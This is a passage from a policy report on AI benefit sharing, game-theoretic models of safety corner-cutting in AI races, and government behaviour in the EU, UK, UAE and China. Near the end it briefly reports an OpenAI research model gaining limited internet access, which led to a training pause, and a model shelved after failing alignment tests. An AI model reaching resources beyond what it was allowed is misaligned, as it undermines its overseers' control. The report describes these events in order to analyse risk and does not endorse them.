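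Even if fully financed, the funds under discussion would do little to slow a race to build frontier AI, because the recipients are the countries least able to join one. A measure meant to slow that race would have to offer something to states near the frontier. Dennis and colleagues think the United States might consider this if it gained an extremely dominant position and wanted to reassure its competitors, but they expect it to face greater political and security obstacles than ordinary aid.

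The funds could still improve safety modestly. A country with people who can test AI is less likely to deploy a bad system in a hurry, and a government that benefits from international cooperation has more reason to accept its rules. But the main argument for the funds is that they would help poorer countries.

### Objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues favour benefit sharing but warn, among other concerns, that markets may spread AI without help. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models such as Llama 2, and prices keep falling. This is a good objection to subsidising ordinary chatbots, but a much weaker one to paying for power lines, internet connections and trained staff, whose costs don't fall when developers release better models.

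Sharing may also be too hard to organise. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023, so potential recipients have reason to doubt new promises. Nobody has settled how to divide the money. If a $3 billion fund were split equally, each of the UN's 193 members would get about $15.5 million, but if it were split by population, India would get more than $500 million and Tuvalu about $4,000.

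The most serious warning is that sharing could spread the means to do harm. Criminals or governments could use a powerful model to launch cyberattacks or help develop biological weapons. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Having more frontier developers could also increase the pressure to skip tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could keep the most capable models on their own servers, and that cloud companies could check whether customers are using shared compute to train dangerous models.

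Those safeguards would leave the recipient less independent, because a government gains little control over its own AI if it receives compute on condition that foreigners monitor its use. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which non-nuclear states accepted for security but increasingly resent because it preserves the nuclear powers' advantage.

A leading state could also use sharing to coerce others. It could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could share a model, wait until hospitals and ministries relied on it, and then threaten to cut them off. Leading states may also refuse to share, and Dennis and colleagues expect them to be most reluctant when AI is most strategically important.

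### Where to start

Dennis and colleagues would begin with help that gives nobody a dangerous capability. Leading states could pay for digital infrastructure and work with companies and international bodies to support AI applications for specific tasks in health, farming and public services. The UN's scientific panel finds that such applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

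In a small project in Nepal, an organisation called Possible set up open-source health records, equipped telemedicine centres with donated machines and trained community health workers in remote areas to use AI-assisted diagnosis, according to the United Nations. Such a project could help clinics a lot, but it would be of almost no use to a state trying to build a frontier model.

Larger schemes need negotiation first. Dennis and colleagues recommend a dedicated forum where countries can say whether they would prefer money, models or compute, and leading states can say what guarantees they would give. They also want poorer countries to have a real part in decisions about AI generally. They suggested the UN's Global Dialogue as a possible host. Its new co-chairs were planning the second session in November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI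 to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session lasted two days and also had to cover AI's risks, its opportunities and human oversight, which left little time to bargain over who would pay for what.

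## Does a gap between countries make them cut corners? What the formal models say

Defenders of a wide lead expect a country far ahead of its rivals to take its time, while supporters of sharing expect a country that has fallen behind to take risks. Both effects could occur, since they involve different countries, and the overall danger depends on which is larger. Game theorists have studied this with small mathematical models of a race.

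Almost all of these models assume that safety work slows a competitor down and that a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it. A state that rushes therefore gets all the benefit of moving faster but shares the danger with its rivals. The models show what a calculating government would do under stated conditions, and so which conditions an argument depends on, but they aren't evidence of how governments behave.

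### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

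A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing state can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

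*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or more simply *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/*e*, the trailing state could profit by undercutting it. Going below Δ/*e* would only add risk, because the leader already wins at Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e* when Δ is less than *e*, and at 1 otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues' paper has the same rule, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses it to study profit-sharing.

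If *e* is 1 and the gap is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader chose 0.7, the trailing state could win with a safety level just under 0.1. It would do so because a nearly 10 per cent chance of success is better than the zero it gets from losing. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. In an exact tie, neither state takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

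These alarming figures depend on extreme hostility as well as on the gap. A government that feared human extinction would presumably much prefer a rival's safe success to a disaster, so its hostility, *e*, would be small. If *e* is 0.2, a gap of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

The model has no unit of time, but the gap and the safety level share a scale, so with a gap of 0.6 the leader could reach 60 per cent of complete safety before losing its lead. If complete safety delayed a developer by a year, an eight-month American lead over China would be a gap of 0.67, and the risk at maximum enmity would be 33 per cent. If the delay were four years, the same lead would be a gap of only 0.17, and the risk would be 83 per cent. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, so knowing the lead in months isn't enough to tell whether the gap is wide.

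### Trailing states that gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team decides once and the technology never gets safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that can wait and learn. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In every round, it can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

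The most capable version is the most likely to win the race and also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. If a round brings neither victory nor disaster, the race continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each gets −1 if there is a disaster. Since *e* is less than 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

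A state at the lowest level has only one version to deploy, and it is risky. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, a state has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys at the limit of its knowledge, and a 1 per cent chance if it deploys one step below that limit.

A simplified calculation shows when a trailing state would gamble on deploying its technology. Suppose deployment would win the race 3 per cent of the time, cause a disaster 11 per cent of the time and otherwise have no effect. If the state expects to lose unless it deploys, the gamble has an expected gain of 0.03*e* and an expected loss of 0.11(1 − *e*), so it is worth taking when *e* is above about 0.79. Once the state had caught up, it could deploy equally powerful technology with a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

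A trailing state is dangerous when it is both hostile and fairly capable, and in that case the risk falls if it catches up. If it is less hostile, or its technology is too weak to win, it prefers to wait, and catching up raises the risk by giving it something worth deploying. The overall risk is often lowest when the trailing state has almost no chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only when the weaker version is fairly safe, the most capable version carries a moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where the states could settle into more than one equilibrium, the paper considers only the least risky one, so its results describe a best case.

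The pattern also holds with more than two states. It holds even when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, because wanting to beat the rival is enough to make a state take the risk. This case is closer to what happens when a ministry puts an untested system in charge of benefit claims.

In this model, safer technology does not always mean less danger. In an example with *e* at 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state waits until it has caught up. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each use safer but lead both states to stop waiting.

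### Why the models disagree about a tie

The two models give different results for evenly matched states mainly because they treat small advantages differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state with the higher score always wins, so when two states are level, the slightest cut in safety decides the race, and each cut provokes another. In Stafford and colleagues' model, luck matters and a state that is behind can still win, so a small cut in safety helps much less. A state that is level with its rival can also hope to be first to master the technology.

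The models also differ in how the trailing state causes harm. In the older model, it does so only by threatening to undercut the leader. It never wins, so its own recklessness never causes the disaster. In the newer model, the trailing state deploys bad technology itself. This seems more realistic for a military or a government department, which can use an inferior system without winning the race first. But the newer model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show how risk changes as a gap slowly closes.

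Stafford and colleagues also expect that if a race ended when the trailing state gave up, states would cut the most corners shortly before then. A leader trying to turn a moderate lead into an unbeatable one might therefore face its most dangerous period before it succeeds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also studies falling behind, using a laboratory experiment with pairs of people.

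In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give another reason why a tie might be safer. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what is known to be safe.

In one stable outcome of the model, the trailing firm always races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. This restraint can last because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other may do the same.

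Restraint isn't guaranteed, however. Of these two patterns, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will always race gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it races, even though the difference is only about 1.5 per cent. If safety knowledge is very far behind, the leader never pauses.

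### A choice between pausing and racing

The models described so far let competitors choose among several levels of caution or speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that can only pause or race. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant tasks.

Four variables determine what the states do:

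- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, compares the harm of losing control with the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much room there is for the weaker state to win.

These variables determine which of four strategic worlds the states are in. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the trailing state races to overtake it.

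Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the cost at which each state would switch from racing to pausing. The results below assume the largest possible winner's advantage (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Tie (Δ = 0) | Middling gap (Δ = 0.1) | Wide gap (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, trailing state races |
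| 2.5 times | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both race | Leader pauses, trailing state races |
| 5 times | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause | Both pause |

When losing control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, the middling gap is the worst. The trailing state does better by racing even if the leader pauses, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore it. With the wide gap, the leader can pause and still have an 82 per cent chance of winning. The risk of disaster is then about 2.7 per cent (18 per cent × 15 per cent), compared with 15 per cent when both race.

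Roussel and colleagues assumed that 15 per cent risk, setting a racing state's safety level at 0.85 and a pausing state's at 1, regardless of the gap between them. They based the figure on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. But beliefs about the overall danger from AI don't show how much of it comes from racing. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead, the cost needed to make mutual pausing stable in a tie would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9 times the value of a safe win.

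"Pausing" is also a misleading name, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the race and build superintelligence with no risk. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence, at least while the moratorium lasted. The paper's case for a moratorium is therefore weaker than its title suggests, although its point about fear of catastrophe is sound.

The model also doesn't show how much governments fear losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it will be safe. That is a reason to look closely at their reading of the politics, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

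In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about two equal rivals already in a race, each expecting the other to press ahead. If the risk of catastrophe is the same whether a state deploys or waits, the expected harm is also the same and doesn't affect its choice. Increasing the severity of the possible catastrophe would then not slow the race.

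Fear of disaster restrains a state only if holding back makes disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses may still win and build the AI safely. A clear leader has more reason than a weak follower to believe it could do this. But if the leader expected a reckless rival to deploy soon regardless of what the leader did, Tan's argument would apply to the leader too.

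### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. The average risk of disaster is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

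When states know each other's strength as well as their own, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can see that it has little room for caution. When each state knows only its own strength, weak states take the risks, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. Which case is riskier depends on the conditions. Making everyone's strength public can reduce the risk when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than capability.

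Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In the most decisive race, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety is again Δ/*e*. Races usually become safer as luck matters more, because sacrificing safety then raises the chance of victory by less.

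When capabilities are revealed in the model, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, and states that turn out to be close cut more corners. The harm from close races outweighs the benefit only when races are quite decisive. In one simulation with *e* at 0.9, the harm began to outweigh the benefit when a performance lead of 0.2 gave a 77 per cent chance of winning.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, publicity made the Americans hurry, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed them that they were narrowly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate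 their model, so the cases don't test it.

Openness helps more when rivals can respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that secretly speeds up gains an advantage until its rival notices. The longer it can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to speed up, so long delays in detection can make restraint impossible at moderate levels of danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so seeing a rival's strength can't help them keep a bargain.

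Governments can already test each other's released AI models, but they mostly can't see what developers have built but not yet released. Disclosing this work might make two states rush if it showed that they were almost level. Disclosure would be most useful alongside an agreement that let each state slow down when the other did.

### More competitors

If more countries build AI at home, there could be more competitors near the frontier. Armstrong and colleagues find that this usually makes a race more dangerous. With maximum enmity, known capabilities and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The extra teams narrow the average capability gap between the top two from one-third to one-sixth.

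A new competitor matters here only if it comes first or second, because the leader's safety depends on its distance from the runner-up, so a small country training a modest language model would change nothing. As an exception, extra teams slightly reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

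Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, every competitor ends up with a usable product, and the probability of disaster depends only on the least cautious competitor. A competitor that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its precautions to match that rival's.

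All the rivals end up equally cautious, at a level that depends on whichever one values winning most. A government that cares about safety could therefore behave just like one that doesn't. Their levels of caution would converge less if each careless developer added its own risk, because one government's caution would then do some good even if others were reckless.

In Polborn's model, the risk of disaster is usually highest with two competitors. Suppose the competitor keenest to win values victory at a tenth of the harm from a disaster. When small advantages matter moderately, the risk in the safest stable outcome is 6.7 per cent with two competitors and 4.5 per cent with five. When small advantages matter ten times as much, the figures are 42 and 32 per cent. The risk is lower with five because a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins. These figures are again best cases,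 because it is always also stable for everyone to be completely reckless.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, supports the more pessimistic view of how the number of competitors affects risk. Gan models AI companies that gain from arriving early but each bear only part of the danger they create. If adding companies leaves the industry's total danger at a given speed unchanged, each company races harder, because its own speed accounts for a smaller share of that danger. If each new company adds as much danger as the existing ones, companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's numerical examples.

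The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about how risks combine. Polborn assumes there is one hidden limit that a single reckless competitor can cross, while Gan assumes every developer is a separate source of danger. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for AI, since different models can fail in different ways.

### Predictions for different gaps

The models measure different kinds of gap, so "wide" and "narrow" are only rough labels here. For Stafford and colleagues, a wide gap means the trailing state's technology is too weak to give it a real chance of winning.

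| Model | Wide gap | Middling gap | Narrow gap or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, known capabilities | Leader chooses complete safety if Δ is at least *e* | Leader cuts some corners | Leader takes few precautions, or none in a tie |
| Stafford and colleagues, high enmity | Low risk, because the trailing state can't win by gambling | High risk, because the trailing state gambles | Lower risk, because both can deploy a safer version |
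| Stafford and colleagues, moderate enmity | Low risk | Trailing state waits | Higher risk, because both deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues, loss of control 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good | Leader pauses, trailing state races | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, known capabilities | States compete less | Moderate corner-cutting | Heavy corner-cutting if small advantages usually decide the race |
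| Fudenberg and Koh | Trailing firm races, leader may pause | Trailing firm races, leader may pause | Lasting joint restraint is possible, but so is a race |
| Polborn | No prediction | No prediction | All match the most reckless competitor |

The table partly supports both sides of the argument about equality. A very wide lead is usually safe if the leader uses it to be cautious. A close race can be safe if the technology improves with waiting, or if each state can see and respond to what the other does. The hardest case to make safe is a hostile state that is behind but still has a chance. Helping it catch up or pulling further ahead could reduce the risk, but either might increase it along the way.

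### Doubtful assumptions

Most of these models describe a race for a single prize, which ends when someone wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody builds a second AI after the first succeeds. Real developers release new models every few months, and a country that comes second can still sell AI, use it in its hospitals and try to be first next time. If losing does so little harm, enmity and the winner's advantage are smaller, and so is the pressure to cut corners.

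But a loser that keeps going can still cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests in their model, the risk rises. Each state benefits less from its own caution, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. Assuming a single prize therefore exaggerates the reward for haste and leaves out some of the danger that remains after the race.

The models also treat a government as one decision-maker with one view of the national interest. Roussel and colleagues admit that presidents think about elections as well as national survival. The models of states also leave out competition between companies in the leading country, which can use up the time that a national lead provides.

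Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less than it does, and that a common rule for all of them would reduce the risk much more. None of the models of states explains how a government would impose such a rule.

The most questionable assumption is that safety work always slows development. This is reasonable when a developer has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for three more months. But some safety work also makes a model more useful. For example, a cyber-defence agency gains little from a tool that breaks the agency's network. Gan partly allows for this by assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no computing power of its own.

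The trade-off probably varies a lot between uses. A developer racing towards superintelligence might gain a great deal by skipping a test for rare but catastrophic behaviour, because the model could work well until it failed. A ministry that skipped basic tests of a benefits system might have to withdraw it within weeks and start again, which would take longer than testing it properly.

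## Do people and governments behave as the models predict?

Game theorists' models of AI races assume that competitors calculate, and few researchers have checked whether people do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this directly in an online experiment, reported in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Nobody can run such an experiment on governments, so the evidence about them is what they have said about falling behind and what they then did.

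### A race between pairs of strangers

The players were paid online research participants. Each played a company racing another player's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned 1.4 more points, whatever the opponent did.

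Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied after making unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a winner who had made three unsafe moves out of nine had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

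In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always moved safely would tie and earn 59 points each. Two who always moved unsafely would also tie, and could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90 per cent is to begin safely and then copy the opponent.

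People did not play that way. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Players chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.)

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

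The higher rate of unsafe play in the 10 per cent version is weak evidence that risk matters, because that version was added later and its players were different. South Africans made up 69 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The maximum risk has no significant effect once the regressions control for nationality and other personal differences. To reproduce the overall pattern with a model of how strategies spread, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players responded only weakly to differences in earnings. Models may therefore overestimate how precisely states weigh the harm from a catastrophe.

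### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found the results that gave the paper its title through exploratory analysis, after their hypotheses had failed. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. Its coefficients were 0.640 (p = 0.001) and 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the two fullest regressions, the second of which also controls for the player's first move. By either estimate, when a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would move unsafely next. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to about 65 per cent.

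In the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for each pair's general level of recklessness, the coefficient falls to 0.282, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway.

The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players' last moves were safe, each extra step ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (change in log-odds −0.296, p = 0.048). The effect is not statistically significant when the regression leaves out the first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113) or when the registered type of regression is used (−0.286, p = 0.064).

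The effect also depends on the player's own last move. If that move was unsafe and the opponent's was safe, the coefficient becomes +0.170 (−0.296 + 0.466), so players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. Position has no significant effect in a simpler regression that averages over all these situations. It would therefore overstate these results to say that falling behind drives unsafe development.

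The rules of the game may explain part of the effect that remains. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect 1.4 extra points from every unsafe move at no risk. Falling behind made unsafe moves less risky, so players who were behind could have made more of them without being afraid.

The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas most formal models of AI races assume a disaster that hurts everyone. Both players started level, and the gap between them could grow by at most half a step a round, so the game did not reproduce the lasting gap between the United States and a country without a data centre. A government also has advisers, a parliament and years to decide, and competes for much more than £2. If governments behave at all like these players, they probably react more to what a rival does than to how far ahead it is.

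### Europe's delayed rules

The EU's delay to its AI Act is the clearest case of a government easing AI rules while worrying about falling behind. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose report on competitiveness shapes much EU policy, told an audience in Brussels that carrying on as usual meant resigning Europe to "falling behind". He said that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models the previous year, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He asked the EU to pause the next stage of the Act, which covers high-risk uses in areas such as health and critical infrastructure.

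The European Commission proposed a delay two months later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay became law on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's Council of ministers, gives the new start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months late, and August 2028 for AI inside products, a year late. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who presented the law, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

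Another reason besides competitiveness, according to the law firm Cooley, was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. The EU also made some rules stricter in the same law. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it cut the extra time developers had to start labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

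The EU talked about racing, then postponed some rules without repealing them. The delay does little to close the gap Draghi measured in who builds large models, because the postponed rules mostly govern how companies and public bodies use AI in sensitive settings. Until August 2028, a year longer than planned, hospitals, for example, will be able to buy medical devices containing AI that haven't been through the Act's checks. It is too early to know what difference the delay makes, because the original deadline for stand-alone systems passed only four months ago and the one for AI inside products was August 2027.

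### British defence and the war in Ukraine

Britain's armed forces are trying to keep up with enemies more than with the leaders in AI. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) says the review's vision requires a revolution in how Britain buys and uses technology to match its adversaries. The review opens with a pledge by John Healey, the defence secretary, to make the army ten times more lethal by combining drones, autonomy, AI and traditional armour, according to Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*.

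The UK had promised to innovate at a wartime pace, but the money came slowly. The government presented its defence investment plan on 30 June 2026, almost thirteen months after the review (Singsit, 2026, *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment*). The plan gives drones and autonomous systems £5 billion over four years. On 2 December, the AI minister announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies (Cabinet Office, 2026, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*).

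Slow spending doesn't guarantee careful deployment. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write that a new government has committed even more strongly to its plans for AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns of secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. If Overton is right about the secrecy, outsiders can't easily find out whether the armed forces have skipped any tests, so the British case is good evidence of urgent language but only weak evidence of skipped precautions.

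Other countries are also spending more on military AI. In a Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) cites an estimate that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice their total for 2024. Bego attributes much of this interest to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which showed how useful cheap commercial technology could be in battle. Many governments have since made it easier for technology companies to win defence contracts.

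A war gives armies a reason to adopt AI quickly, whether or not their country is behind in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have pursued contracts with the US Department of Defense, so the United States, which leads in AI, is also adopting military AI quickly. The reason may be fear that a rival will catch up, or it may be lessons from the war in Ukraine.

### Abu Dhabi's 2027 target

Abu Dhabi doesn't give fear of falling behind as a motive for its plan to become the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, though the plan looks like a race. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* promises AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) over three years to automate all government processes, introduce more than 200 AI systems and make the emirate a global leader. Wesam Lootah, the official in charge of digital government, calls the work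 "a partnership, not a competition" in Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government*.

In April 2026 the federal government of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, would run half of its sectors and services within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they make the change. A minister who delays a system for more testing may therefore be judged less favorably. However, the Dubai Media Office also reports that the plan calls for a phased rollout with continuous assessment, and that the cabinet later approved training for 80,000 employees and a first list of services.

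Much of this is already happening in Abu Dhabi. Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that AI resolves more than 95 per cent of requests on the emirate's main service platform by itself, and that another system renews trade licences and disability cards before anyone asks. He also said a human was "always" in the loop at every stage, but his examples were telephone support, video support and home visits for residents who are stuck. None was of an official checking a decision before it takes effect.

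The United Arab Emirates is behind the United States and China in AI and is deploying it quickly. A theory of perceived backwardness would predict this, but prestige, lower costs and ministers' personal incentives explain it at least as well.

### Signs of restraint

Competition probably does not always lead to haste. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

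If the American lead over China was seven to nine months, an eleven-day pause used up only about a twentieth of it. OpenAI took a bigger commercial risk by stopping, because its American competitors were much closer. But it released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and shelving the earlier one seems to have set the company back by weeks rather than months. The episode shows that a developer in a close race will sometimes stop after a serious incident, but it is much weaker evidence that one would accept a long delay.

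China is behind in AI, but on 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A government that only cut corners to catch up wouldn't do this. However, the promise still has to become binding standards, and not all Chinese AI rules are meant to prevent accidents. Chatham House describes China's approach as focused on regime stability and control over data as well as public safety.

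Most other trailing states have stayed out of the race to build frontier models. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and that even China seems to prioritise spreading less advanced AI through everyday life. France concentrates on a few scientific fields with direct benefits, such as health care. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations for AI research and applications by 2030. A model with one leader and one follower can't represent this kind of competition between neighbours.

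When governments choose to focus on adopting AI, that is evidence against a rush to build the most advanced models. But it doesn't show that they are careful, since they can still deploy badly tested systems. Bego expects China and smaller countries to be better placed to spread AI and find uses for it than to build the most advanced models.

### Rivalry between companies

Competition between companies in the United States may affect the speed of frontier AI development more than inequality between countries does. Companies decide when to finish testing most models, and they own most of the chips. No foreign country is ahead of the United States, so if developers rushed mainly because their country was behind, American developers should be among the least rushed. But Bego reports that the largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure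 in 2025 to stay ahead.

Rivalry between American companies seems to explain the timing of frontier releases better than fear that China might catch up. Developers could say they are hurrying because of China, and race models also predict that a leader with a narrow advantage will hurry. But a lead of seven to nine months over China is a long time for companies that release new models every few months, while a domestic competitor can take their customers within weeks.

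It explains much less of what governments do. The EU's delay, Britain's drone budget and the Emirati deadlines were political decisions in places with few or no frontier developers. Companies can still influence such decisions by selling to governments. Abu Dhabi is giving its civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an American AI assistant, according to the Department of Government Enablement.

The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other. Bego uses the term "patriotic tech" for the growing closeness between AI companies and national security agencies. Companies present their work as supporting American government objectives, and strategic worries could push the government to sustain the industry's spending if investors lose patience. American companies would want to move fast anyway, and competition with China gives them a respectable public reason to do so, so their statements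 about China are poor evidence of their motives.

### More racers or more users

Sovereign AI programmes have so far added many users of AI but hardly any competitors at the frontier. Only 21 of the 184 projects in the CNAS index involve training a model from scratch, and such projects can have budgets far below those at the frontier, as South Korea's A.X K1 did. Europe's planned gigafactories are a more serious attempt to compete, but together they would have roughly as many chips as the largest American data centre already has.

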